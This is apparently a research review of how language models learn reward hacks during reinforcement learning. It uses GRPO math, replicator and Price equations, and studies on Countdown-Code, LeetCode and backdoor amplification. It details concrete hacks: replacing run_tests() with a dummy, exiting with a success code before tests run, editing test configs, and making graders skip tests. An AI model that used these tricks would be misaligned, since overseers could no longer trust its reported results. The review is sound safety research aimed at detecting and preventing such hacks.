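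One method adds synthetic news articles, research papers and blog posts to the training text before reinforcement learning. These documents describe certain hacks as if they were common knowledge. The other describes the hacks in the prompt during reinforcement learning. In both cases, the environments allow three hacks: returning an object that counts as equal to anything, ending the program with a success code before the tests run, and changing a configuration file so that the test framework reports a pass.

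Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute generated about 70,000 such documents and trained four models on them, two from the Olmo family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. After training, the models mentioned the specific hacks in 25% to 30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, up from 0% to 7%. But they hacked only very rarely on coding tasks without hints, where the original models never hacked.

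Both Olmo models then learned to hack during reinforcement learning, in each of two runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Even for Olmo, Golechha and colleagues had to encourage exploration. They used larger groups, which give a rare hack more chances to appear, and loosened the limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability.

When the prompt described the hacks, all four models learned them at most of the training settings, even though it also prohibited them. In contrast, hacking fell below 20% when Khalifa and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to touch the test. But the stricter of their two warnings also reduced the true reward to zero, so the model was no longer solving the problems either.

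A hack that a model learns from a prompt can also remain dependent on that prompt. In one version of the training, Khalifa and colleagues used a prompt that mentioned the loophole, and the models exploited it nearly 100% of the time. Once the mention was removed, the hacking almost disappeared.

### Models that found hacks without help

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov provide the best evidence that models can discover exploits through sampling. They trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on varied coding environments with loopholes, using no synthetic documents and never telling the models that hacks existed. Both models found their first hacks fairly easily, helped by a curriculum that encouraged exploration.

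One environment tested programs in many different ways so that no single hack would always work. GPT-OSS still found one that did, by replacing the program that runs the test commands with a dummy that always reports success. Yudelson and Ivanov hadn't expected any universal hack to exist, so they can't have hinted at it.

GPT-OSS 120b had failed to learn hacking in the experiment by Golechha and colleagues, even after reading thousands of documents about it. The environments probably account for part of the difference. Golechha and colleagues built in three hacks, while Yudelson and Ivanov's environments allowed many, which makes it more likely that at least one appears. A hack with a 1 in a million chance per rollout has a 12% chance of appearing in 128,000 rollouts. With 20 such hacks, the chance that at least one appears is 92%.

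Models also differ in how readily they find hacks. Kimi K2.5, which started with a lower tendency to hack, never found one in SWE-Fixer, a software-repair environment where GPT-OSS learned to make the test framework skip every test. Yudelson and Ivanov also report secondhand that Anthropic had a very hard time getting Claude to find hacks without documents or prompts. If so, the hacking rates from that work are little help in estimating how often a production run would find a hack unaided.

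The most direct evidence that models don't easily discover exploits comes from *Investigating reward hacking*, by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and put a clue to the exploit in each problem description. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters still learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. Some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution that passed because the tests were weak.

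EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 13 of the exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. The two models had similar ability to find exploits but very different tendencies to use them, which matches the gap between knowing about exploits and using them in the models trained on synthetic documents.

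In Countdown-Code, where Qwen3-8B ended up hacking almost every time, a single edit works on every problem, and the model had seen that edit in the examples. In EleutherAI's problems, an exploit works only where the matching fault exists, so a model has to discover a new exploit for each kind of fault. This difference may explain why these results seem to conflict with Countdown-Code's.

### A behavior that looked absent before training

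Reinforcement learning can make a behavior common even if it was too rare to notice beforehand. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) studied this as a security problem in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*. They fine-tuned two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, to have a weak tendency to get answers from an unauthorized outside source. Before reinforcement learning, the models did this in at most 0.2% of cases. After ordinary GRPO on clean data, they did it in 40% to 98% of cases on training tasks and 13% to 30% on new tasks.

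The reward reinforced use of the outside source because that source gave correct answers more often than the models did. Lai and colleagues expect that reinforcement learning would not change a planted behavior that had no effect on reward, and would suppress one that lowered it.

In the Qwen3-8B run, the measured rate stayed at exactly 0% for the first 144 steps and was close to 100% by step 300. Lai and colleagues list 64 rollouts per step for this model, so those 144 steps amount to about 9,200 rollouts. A behavior with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each rollout has a 40% chance of not appearing in that many. A developer who checked the model before training or during the first hundred steps would have seen no sign that the rate would rise.

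The strength of the planted tendency also mattered. A second version of Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned with a smaller share of planted examples, and the same 600 steps did not amplify its tendency. It had the same incentive as the first version, but its initial tendency was too weak for the incentive to reinforce.

Lai and colleagues planted the behavior themselves, so their results show what happens to a rare behavior once it exists, not how often such a behavior arises by accident. The hacks in o4-mini's solutions are better evidence of how often that happens, because nobody planted them.

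### A toy model of the starting point

The research group Geodesic published a toy model in 2026 that helps explain why the starting point matters so much. The model chooses among a few behaviors, and each has a score $\theta_i$ that sets its probability $\pi_i$. Training changes the scores by

$$\Delta\theta_i \propto \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of a behavior and $\bar{r}$ is the current average reward. A behavior gains from earning more than average, but also from being common, because training strengthens it only when the model samples it.

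In Geodesic's main example, honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks, so it earns 0.8 on average. A hack always earns 1, and failure earns 0. The table applies the formula to three mixes of behavior.

| Honest / hack / failure | Average reward | Push on honest work | Push on the hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 1% / 89% | 0.09 | +0.071 | +0.009 |
| 50% / 1% / 49% | 0.41 | +0.195 | +0.006 |
| 99% / 1% / 0% | 0.802 | −0.002 | +0.002 |

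At first, honest work gains much faster than the hack, even though the hack earns more, because the model samples honest work ten times as often. Once failures disappear, the average reward is slightly above 0.8, so honest work earns less than average and the model starts to use it less often. A model that begins with few hacks can therefore learn the honest method first and turn to hacking later. The two Countdown-Code models that hacked without examples followed a similar course, turning to hacking when their true reward leveled off.

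If two behaviors earn the same reward, training widens the gap in favor of the one that starts out more common. This could explain why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct settled on overwriting the test. Changing the target would have earned the same reward, but o4-mini's examples had already made overwriting more common.

In simulations with small batches, runs from the same starting point ended differently depending on which behaviors appeared by chance in the first few steps. Some starting points that led to honest work in the exact calculation led to hacking in some of these runs.

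In the toy model, the hack always comes to dominate eventually, as long as it earns more reward and has a nonzero probability. This result is hard to apply to real training, where that could take longer than any run. The Countdown-Code model with clean examples solved about 78% of its problems, close to the toy model's 80%, and its hacking rate was still near zero when training ended. Geodesic cautions that the toy model doesn't prove the same effects occur in language models. The toy model has only one task, and its exact dynamics depend on how it turns scores into probabilities.

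### Telling the sources apart

The evidence is strongest for SFT as a source, because removing the hacks from the SFT examples prevented hacking in an otherwise identical run. But examples containing hacks aren't necessary, since two of the eight Countdown-Code models learned to hack without them, as did GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5 in Yudelson and Ivanov's environments.

Those exceptions don't establish that the models discovered their exploits during the experiments either. Developers had already trained all of these models before the experiments began. If that training included leaky tests or a cheating teacher, the models may have been repeating hacks they had already learned. Gui blames leaky environments for answer-hunting, but a model has to search for a leaked answer before it can be rewarded for finding it, so the leak doesn't show whether the model had learned to search earlier.

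Pretraining is the hardest source to test because every model in these studies had already been trained on web text. A fair test would be to pretrain two models on the same text, but include pages describing tricks for fooling tests in only one model's data, and then give both the same reinforcement learning. The synthetic documents are a partial substitute. They show that training on descriptions of hacks can be enough for some models, but Golechha and colleagues used these documents undiluted, so the descriptions were far more concentrated than they would be in ordinary web text.

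Researchers could use their existing equipment to test whether the first hack is found by chance. If each rollout has the same fixed probability of producing it, the first hack should appear at very different training steps in repeated runs, and doubling the number of rollouts per step should roughly halve the number of steps before it appears. If training first has to make some earlier behavior more common, such as opening the test file, the first hack should follow a rise in that behavior, at a similar point in each run. Sampling a million rollouts from the untrained model would also help by measuring the starting probability directly instead of reporting it as zero.

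To test whether a model can devise a hack that nobody supplied, researchers could build a loophole into a made-up tool that no web page or example solution describes.

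## How training multiplies a rare hack

When a hack first earns reward, how strongly training reinforces it depends on how many other rollouts in its group also earned reward. In a group of 16, a lone success gets an advantage of 3.87, almost four times what it would get if half the group had succeeded. Reinforcing rare successes this strongly helps a model learn tasks it can barely do, but it reinforces rare hacks just as strongly.

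### The push on a lone success

Suppose a share $p$ of a group's rollouts earn 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean reward is then $p$. Squaring a reward of 0 or 1 leaves it unchanged, so the variance is $p - p^2$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A success scores $1-p$ above the mean and a failure scores $p$ below it. Dividing by the standard deviation gives

$$A_{\text{success}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \qquad\qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

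Mroueh (2025) derives the same weights in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. GRPO mostly reinforces successes when they are rare and mostly penalizes failures when successes are common. The table gives the values for a group of 16.

| Successes in the group | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Sum over all successes | Each success, without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
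| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 3.87 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 1 | −1 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 3.87 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

A success is reinforced most strongly when it is the only one in its group, but the total reinforcement across successes is largest when half the group succeeds. A rare hack is therefore reinforced strongly in the few groups where the model samples it and not at all in the others.

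Without division by the standard deviation, a success has an advantage of $1-p$ and a failure has $-p$. A lone success then gets less than twice as much as a success in a half-solved group. The division gives extra weight to tasks that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. It multiplies every advantage in a group by the same number, so it can't favor a hack over an honest solution in the same group. (Some versions of GRPO also divide by a rollout's length, which does treat short and long successes differently.)

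### Limits on drift

GRPO uses clipping to limit how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. With a limit of 20%, a successful rollout stops contributing to the update once its probability reaches 1.2 times what it was at sampling, and a failed one stops at 0.8 times. GRPO usually applies the limit to each token separately, so the probability of a whole rollout can change by more than 20%.

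PPO's clipping limits the relative change in a behavior's probability, so with a 20% limit, a behavior can rise from 0.1% to 0.12% or from 10% to 12%. The limit resets with every new batch, and a behavior that gained the full 20% each time would go from 0.1% to over 50% in 35 batches. If training takes only one step per batch, the limit never applies, because the ratio of new to old probability is still exactly 1 when that step is computed.

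The KL penalty, measured from the starting model, builds up over the whole run. Mroueh works out which model would be the exact optimum under this penalty. For each possible output $o$, the optimum is

$$\pi(o) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(o)\, e^{A(o)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. All successes have the same advantage, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If the starting model produces 200 honest solutions for every hack on a task, so does the optimum.

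That ratio gives no protection on a task where every success is a hack. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of success by at least $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. A hack that starts at one in a million rollouts would end up in 99.8% of them. Real training could reach that share only if the model sampled the hack, but the penalty would do little to prevent it. Mroueh also cites earlier experiments in which models hacked rewards for following formatting rules when this penalty was weak.

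*Rate or Fate?* reaches a similar conclusion for verifiers so unreliable that, without a KL penalty, wrong answers would completely replace right ones. Adding the penalty produces a stable mixture of right and wrong answers, but if the penalty is weak, almost all the answers can still be wrong.

### A hack and an honest solution on one task

In the February task, the full calendar rule and the program that replaced the check function earned the same reward, so training strengthens both. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that pass/fail reward doesn't distinguish between accepted answers. A model that always gives the same accepted answer earns as much as one that alternates among ten, so the reward doesn't push either model to change.

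Equal rewards can still lead to unequal growth, as the update rule in Geodesic's toy model shows. Let $h$ be the probability of an honest solution, $q$ the probability of a hack and $\bar r$ the average reward. Both earn 1, so the rule for their scores $\theta$ becomes

$$\Delta\theta_h \propto h\,(1-\bar r) \qquad\qquad \Delta\theta_q \propto q\,(1-\bar r)$$

The toy model turns scores into probabilities with a softmax, which makes $\log(q/h)$ equal to $\theta_q - \theta_h$. Subtracting one change from the other gives

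$$\Delta \log\frac{q}{h} \propto (q-h)(1-\bar r)$$

As long as some rollouts fail, $1-\bar r$ is positive, and whichever of the two is more common gains on the other. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this result for any two outcomes and any rewards. They also used GRPO to train a small model on a grid with four equally rewarded regions. The model ended up mostly visiting one region, even though training included a bonus for randomness.

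Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 20% of rollouts and hacks in 0.1%. The table compares this starting point with two idealized outcomes. The first applies the softmax rule, with all failures treated as a single behavior, until honest solutions reach 99% of rollouts. The second is the optimum under a KL penalty weak enough that 99% of rollouts succeed.

| | Honest | Hack | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
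| Start | 20% | 0.1% | 79.9% |
| Softmax rule | 99% | 0.025% | 1% |
| Optimum with a KL penalty | 98.5% | 0.49% | 1% |

Under the softmax rule, the hack first rises to 0.125% as failures become less common, then falls as honest solutions displace it. With the KL penalty, the hack and the honest solutions both end up five times as common as at the start. The hack does not become more common relative to the honest solutions in either case.

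Random sampling makes it even harder for a rare hack to spread. With 16 rollouts per group, a hack with a probability of 0.1% appears in only 1.6% of groups. In the others, any honest successes gain probability and the hack loses a little. Lochab and colleagues show that an accepted answer expected much less than once per group is almost never sampled and tends to disappear. They confirmed this in a toy experiment with three correct outputs, where the probability ended up on the one that was most common at the start. When all the correct outputs started equally likely, chance determined which one became dominant. A hack could become dominant in the same way on a task where honest solutions are just as rare.

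The arithmetic of groups therefore explains how training can amplify a rare hack, but not why the hack would overtake a more common honest solution. To do that, the hack needs some other advantage, such as working on many tasks when each honest solution works on only one, succeeding where honest attempts fail, or taking less effort.

### A model that could overwrite its tests

*Steering RL Training*, a study posted on LessWrong in December 2025, tracked how a rare hack became dominant during training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode turned off, on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems, leaving out those it already solved every time. At the start, the model solved about 20% of the training problems.

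The verifier ran its tests through a function named `run_tests()`, which a submission could replace by defining its own function with the same name. The prompt included the name but no mention that the model could replace the function. This was a weaker hint than in Countdown-Code, where the model was given the whole test and had to return an edited copy.

The researchers counted a rollout as a hack if its program passed its own `run_tests()` but failed the real tests. They counted a correct program that also defined `run_tests()` as an attempted hack. Together, these made up 0.09% of the model's answers before training.

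The model trained with GRPO for 200 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem. In every run without an intervention, hacks came to outnumber correct solutions in a training step, typically after 80 to 100 steps. On new problems, the trained models hacked about 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, they solved the problem correctly but still overwrote the test function, so they tried to replace the tests in about 93% of answers. Models trained on the same problems without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

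The models still replaced the test function on new problems where the researchers had changed its name from `run_tests` to similar names chosen at random, so they hadn't just memorized one name. Their replacement functions varied. Some returned immediately without testing anything, some printed the test values instead of checking them, and some contained wrong tests that matched the program's own output. All of them gave the same benefit, so training could reinforce the habit of replacing the function even when the replacement code differed.

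Late in some runs, the model began writing wrong programs with the replacement function instead of correct ones. Once the replacement guarantees the reward, a correct program gets no extra reward. If every rollout in a group passes, each advantage is zero, so training does nothing to maintain the model's ability to solve the problem.

The model may have made some of these replacements because it misunderstood the prompt. The researchers tried a prompt that explained what the function should do, including raising an error for a wrong answer. The model still learned to hack, though in only about 21% of answers. They ran this version only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

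*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, the version of the study for ICLR 2026, adds a second environment, in which a model has medical conversations and is rewarded partly for sycophancy. It reports that this environment also led Qwen3-4B to hack.

### How few hacks started it

Each training step in the study used a total batch of 256 rollouts, 16 for each of 16 problems. At a rate of 0.09%, the model would hack or attempt to hack in 0.23 rollouts per step, or about one every four steps. If the rate had stayed at that level, the first 80 to 100 steps would have produced 18 to 23 hacks or attempts.

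The true number is very uncertain. The researchers tested their models on 113 problems, sampling 10 answers for each, or 1,130 in total. If they measured the 0.09% starting rate on those problems, it represents a single answer. The 95% interval for one answer in 1,130 is about 0.002% to 0.49%, which would mean from less than one to about 125 hacks or attempts over the same period. The rate also rose during that period, so most of the hacks before the takeover probably resulted from earlier reinforcement. The process could plausibly have started with a few rollouts.

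Some of those few rollouts also included correct programs, which would have passed without the replacement. When a wrong program passed because of the replacement, its advantage depended on how many other rollouts solved the same problem. If none did, the hack received an advantage of 3.87. If three others solved it honestly, all four received 1.73.

By the time the hack took over, training had covered 1,280 to 1,600 problems, counting repeats, so each of the 992 problems had come up only once or twice on average. Most problems hadn't come up often enough for the model to learn the hack separately on each one, so updates from different problems must have combined to reinforce it.

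### What removing the hacks did

The researchers also tested whether hacks became more common because they were rewarded. Because they had the real tests, they could identify every hack during training. In one set of runs, they removed hacked rollouts from the update, so they affected neither the group's average nor the model. The final hacking rate fell from 79% to 0.9%. In another set, they kept the hacks but subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for a correct program, and the rate stayed at about 0%.

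These are strong causal tests because the loophole remained and the model could still sample the hack. Hacking became common only when hacked rollouts earned reward and contributed to the update. With either intervention, the models also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. This surprised the researchers, who don't have a settled explanation.

Removing every hack was expected to keep the hack rate at zero, but the rate rose slowly. The filter removed only incorrect programs and kept correct ones that also replaced the test function, so attempted hacks continued to increase.

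Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the general process with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be 1 if a rollout has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which an update changes that rollout's probability. The change in how common the trait is equals

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

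The covariance is positive when the trait tends to occur in the rollouts that training reinforces. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking when the reward does not depend on the trait, as with the failed command in the February example.

The overwritten test function shows how this can happen by accident. Suppose 10 of 100 rollouts on one problem replace the function, and 20% of programs are correct whether or not it is replaced. Then 2 of the 10 rollouts that replace it have correct programs, and the other 8 are hacks. The table treats all 100 rollouts as one group.

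| What training does with the 8 hacks | Rewarded, with replacement | Rewarded, without replacement | Sum of advantages on replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards them | 10 of 10 | 18 of 90 | +16.0 |
| Removes them | 2 of 2 | 18 of 90 | +3.8 |
| Penalizes them | 2 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 0 |

After the hacks are removed, the only programs left that replace the function are correct ones, so replacing it still looks like a perfect predictor of success. The push is weaker but still positive. With the penalty, a hack gets the same reward as an ordinary wrong program, so replacement no longer predicts success and the push disappears. This fits both results of the experiment, although the real groups were smaller and the researchers didn't report these calculations.

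The Price equation is an identity, so it has to hold when every probability is known exactly. Soubki and colleagues tested whether estimates from samples are accurate enough to be useful. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, which was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. They measured how much wrong suggestions swayed the model, and the changes closely matched the estimates from the equation. A developer could use the same method to monitor a habit such as replacing test functions.

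*Steering RL Training* also reports what happens when the penalty misses some hacks. The researchers made their detector wrong at random 10% of the time, and one of three runs still ended in widespread hacking. Every rollout in the right format earned 0.5, and passing earned another 3. When the detector missed 10% of hacks, they earned on average

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest but wrong program earned 0.5. On problems the model couldn't solve, hacking still earned more on average, even though the detector caught nine hacks out of ten and each of those was penalized. The researchers suggest that a penalty of 4 would have prevented this by lowering the average reward for hacking to −0.1. They also warn that larger penalties do more damage when the detector flags an honest solution.

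### Rare proofs that training neglected

He and colleagues found that GRPO tends to neglect rare successes, which seems to contradict the case of the hack that started at 0.09% and took over. They trained the theorem-proving model DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT on about 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. Lean checked every proof, so the successes were real.

For the first 800 theorems, He and colleagues ranked the attempts at each theorem by how likely the starting model was to write them. They then checked which of the correct proofs had become more likely by the end of training. Training raised the likelihood of common proofs much more often than that of rare ones, and almost never raised that of the rarest. The trained model proved more theorems than the starting model with 1 to 16 attempts at each, but fewer with several hundred, because its attempts had become somewhat less varied.

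The advantage formula gives a rare proof the same advantage as a common proof in the same group, so it doesn't explain the bias toward common proofs. He et al. suspect the optimizer, the procedure that turns advantages into changes in the model's weights. They saw the same bias in a toy experiment with a small network that chose among 128 actions. Competition between accepted proofs could also contribute, since common proofs appear in more groups and gain probability partly by taking it from rare ones.

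Taking several update steps on each batch made the rare proofs more likely, because the common ones reached the clipping limit first and later steps then mostly affected the rare ones. Increasing the KL penalty alone preserved variety but didn't make the rare proofs more likely. He and colleagues also lowered the reward of a correct proof by up to 25% if it was common. Combined with two passes over each batch and a stronger KL penalty, this reversed the bias toward common proofs. The model solved 8,065 training theorems, compared with 7,860 under ordinary GRPO and 7,707 with no training.

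The two studies differ in what was rare. In one, it was a particular proof of a particular theorem, and each theorem came up only once during training. In the other, the model replaced the tests, which it could do in any answer to any problem. Each way of replacing them may have been very rare, but all of them strengthened the same habit, which the model could use again on the next problem.

He and colleagues also compared correct proofs of the same theorem, where a rare proof usually appeared alongside common ones. Qwen3-4B solved the LeetCode problems in only about a fifth of its rollouts, so a hack would often have had few honest successes in its group, and sometimes none. Training can make a rare success more likely when the rest of its group fails, even if rare successes do badly alongside common ones.

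This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither study tested it. The studies also differed in their models, tasks and update strength. Researchers could test the explanation by ranking the hacks in the LeetCode runs the way He and colleagues ranked proofs, and checking whether hacks gain less in groups that also contain honest solutions.

Methods that protect rare successes could make hacking worse when the verifier has gaps. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the fraction of the group with the same outcome, to keep a model from settling on one answer. Suppose a group of 16 has seven honest solutions that count as the same outcome, one hack and eight failures. Each honest solution would get 16/7, or about 2.3, and the hack 16. This method preserves useful variety when the verifier is reliable, but here the verifier accepts the hack, which gets seven times the reward of an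 honest solution.

### When one strategy takes over

Competition between successes can affect a whole training run. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) studied runs in which accuracy improved for a while and then dropped abruptly. They saw this with GRPO, with the related algorithms DAPO and GSPO, and with versions of GRPO that had a KL or similar penalty.

Huang and colleagues define a strategy as a set of rollouts that training strengthens or weakens together. In correct solutions to mathematics problems, these sets roughly matched methods that a person would recognize as different. They then prove that training moves nearly all of the probability on a question to a single strategy, under conditions that include small updates, long rollouts and accuracy that stays above zero and below 100%. They also prove that a model needs a minimum number of usable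 strategies to stay accurate across varied questions, and its accuracy collapses when training leaves too few.

Their proof uses each reward minus the group's average, without dividing by the standard deviation. That division changes how much weight each task gets, so the theorem doesn't describe standard GRPO exactly. The proof also relies on several approximations about how slowly parts of the model change. The experiments provide separate support. Huang and colleagues suggested four different methods for each question and added a term that kept any one method from growing much faster than the others. On AIME 2026 problems, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 43.3% with GRPO to 56.7%. Suggesting the methods without the balancing term left accuracy at 43.3%, so the gain came from limiting competition between methods. This result doesn't prove that lost strategies caused every collapse.

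Huang and colleagues also prove that a fixed penalty for drift can't always prevent the takeover. If the best strategy's reward is far enough above the next best, relative to the strength of the penalty, that strategy gets almost all of the probability. This is compatible with Mroueh's result, in which two successes keep their starting ratio only if they earn the same reward.

In this theory, a strategy's gain depends on updates from all the training questions, so the most common strategy on a given question won't necessarily prevail. Huang and colleagues note that a correct but specialized method can lose ground to one that works on more questions, such as brute-force calculation. They studied honest methods, not hacks, but replacing `run_tests()` works on every LeetCode problem in the training set, and no honest algorithm does.

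## How a hack spreads from one task to others

Replacing `run_tests()` works on any LeetCode problem with the same grader, so when training reinforces it on one problem, the model becomes more likely to do it on others.

Suppose 1,000 coding tasks share a faulty grader, and the model makes 16 rollouts for each. It solves each task honestly in 20% of rollouts and uses the same working hack in 0.1%. One pass through the tasks produces about three honest solutions per task and 16 hacks in total. The hack is 200 times rarer than honest solutions on any one task, but over the whole pass it earns reward about five times as often as the honest solution to any one task.

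Honest skills carry over too. A model that learns to handle empty inputs or avoid slow loops can do so on many tasks, and all 3,200 honest solutions may strengthen such skills. But the model still has to work out the rest of the solution for each task, while the hack needs no further work.

### One tendency shared by every task

A small model shows how fast such a hack can spread. Let $z$ be the probability that the model tries the hack, and assume it is the same on every task. Let $s$ be the hack's success rate and $h$ the average success rate of honest attempts. The average reward is $zs + (1-z)h$, and a rollout that tries the hack beats that average by $(1-z)(s-h)$. If training makes a behavior grow in proportion to how far it beats the average, then

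$$\frac{dz}{dt} = z(1-z)(s-h)$$

Biologists call this the replicator equation. The factor $z$ appears because training can strengthen only the hacks that the model samples. The factor $1-z$ slows the growth once most rollouts already hack. The hack spreads if $s > h$ and becomes rarer if $s < h$.

The odds of hacking, $z/(1-z)$, grow exponentially at the rate $s-h$. From a starting value $z_0$, the hack therefore reaches half of all rollouts after

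$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln\left((1-z_0)/z_0\right)}{s-h}$$

For $z_0 = 0.001$, the numerator is about 6.91. If the hack always works and honest attempts succeed 40% of the time, the gap is 0.6 and the hack reaches one half in about 11.5 time units. If honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, the gap is 0.1 and it takes about 69 time units.

| Time units | Hacking rate, gap of 0.6 | Hacking rate, gap of 0.1 |
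|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 11.5 | 50% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 99.4% | 0.7% |
| 69 | almost 100% | 50% |

The grader and the hack are the same in both cases, but a developer who stopped training after 20 units would see a model that almost always hacks in one and a model that appears to hack very rarely in the other.

A time unit has no fixed length in training steps, but the LeetCode runs allow a rough conversion. The hack started at 0.09% and the model solved about 20% of the problems, so the gap was about 0.8. With those numbers in the equation, hacks outnumber correct solutions after 6.8 units. This took 80 to 100 steps in the actual runs, so a unit is 12 to 15 steps. At that rate, a gap of 0.1 would delay the halfway point until roughly step 800 to 1,000, and those runs lasted only 200 steps. This doesn't test the equation, because the length of a unit was chosen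 to fit a single result.

The equation may also understate how much a rare start slows a hack. Under this equation, a hack that begins at one in a million takes only twice as long to reach one half as a hack that begins at one in a thousand. Under the update rule in Geodesic's toy model, which reinforces rare behaviors even more weakly, it would take almost 1,000 times as long. Under both rules, a hack with a gap of 0.1 takes six times as long as one with a gap of 0.6.

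The equation also uses average updates, so it can't show a rare hack disappearing by chance, and it leaves out clipping, the KL penalty and GRPO's division by the standard deviation. It assumes that hacking has no drawbacks and that both success rates stay fixed. In practice, honest success usually rises during training. If the gap between them is 0.6 for five units and then drops to 0.1 because the model has learned the tasks, the hack has reached 2% when the gap drops and needs another 39 units to reach one half. Very hard tasks, or anything else that keeps honest success low, let the hack spread at the faster rate for longer.

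### When the hack works on only some tasks

The biggest simplification is assuming a single tendency to hack that is shared across all tasks. Suppose the hack works on 30% of the tasks and honest attempts succeed 40% of the time on every task. The average reward is then 0.3 for hacking and 0.4 for honest work, so a shared tendency to hack would shrink.

If the model can tell which tasks have the faulty grader, it can learn a separate tendency for each kind of task. The gap is 0.6 on tasks with the faulty grader, so hacking grows there, and −0.4 on the others, where hacking disappears. A test on tasks with sound graders would therefore not detect the hacking.

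*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic finding that suggests models learn to tell environments apart. Simple classifiers could separate more hackable environments from less hackable ones using Claude Fable 5's internal representations, and the distinction grew over training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell.

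A model can also carry something broader than a particular line of code from one task to another. Models trained on Countdown-Code learned to overwrite a test and later hard-coded answers on HumanEval. After EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS models on examples of hacks, the models also used exploits they hadn't practiced significantly more often, whether or not the prompt asked them to hack. These exploits range from adding a certain string as a comment to changing the inputs the grader uses to compute its expected outputs. No single piece of code covers both, so the models must have learned something more general, perhaps a habit of checking the grader for faults. This is evidence of what can carry over, but it doesn't measure how fast reinforcement learning spreads it.

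### Traits that come along with reward

The Price equation describes the same process without assuming one tendency for all tasks. In this equation, a trait grows when it tends to occur in the rollouts that training reinforces.

The full equation has a second term for cases where training changes an output's trait score but not the output itself. This can happen when the trait is inside the network, such as the activity of an internal feature. Whether a program replaces a test function depends only on the program itself, so the second term is zero for that trait.

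For any one task, the probabilities of all possible rollouts add up to 1 before and after an update. Some rollouts can gain only if others for the same task lose. With a fixed mix of $N$ tasks, the overall change in a trait is therefore the average of the covariances within each task:

$$\Delta T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{Cov}_i(\omega, s)$$

Here $s$ is the trait score and $\omega$ is the factor by which the update changes a rollout's probability. If rollouts gain probability in proportion to how far their reward exceeds their task's average, each covariance is proportional to $z_i(1-z_i)$ times the reward gap on that task. When $z_i$ is the same on every task, this becomes the replicator equation above. A trait can therefore spread even if it lowers reward on some tasks, as long as the average covariance across tasks is positive.

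Soubki and colleagues first tried the equation on a simulated policy, a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. Every action had a hidden quality that set its chance of reward. Some actions also had a trait that correlated with quality but had no effect on reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

The trait spread without any transfer, because nothing the policy learned about one prompt could affect another. The trait was associated with success on many prompts, and the policy learned it separately on each. This requires repetition, and with 64 prompts per update and 2,000 updates, each prompt came up about 250 times. The LeetCode runs had no such repetition, so the hack there must have spread mainly through transfer.

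Their experiment with suggested answers is closer to that case, because a language model saw newly sampled questions at every update. After training with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, the models were no more swayed by wrong hints than before. With hints that were right half the time, one of three runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint. With hints that were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of three runs did.

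The questions had four options, so following a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing. While the model is still bad at arithmetic, following a more accurate hint gets more reward than guessing, and the model can do this on every question. But the habit can keep it from learning arithmetic, which would get more reward. Without hints, the same small model learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly, whereas a model that always follows a hint that is right half the time gets about half the reward. In the runs where the model didn't end up always following the hint, it may have learned enough arithmetic before the habit became dominant.

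Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base during 20 steps of training on arithmetic word problems. Features initially associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. The equation's estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes. But the features leveled off after three to five steps while accuracy kept improving, so their initial correlation with reward indicated the direction of the change but not its size.

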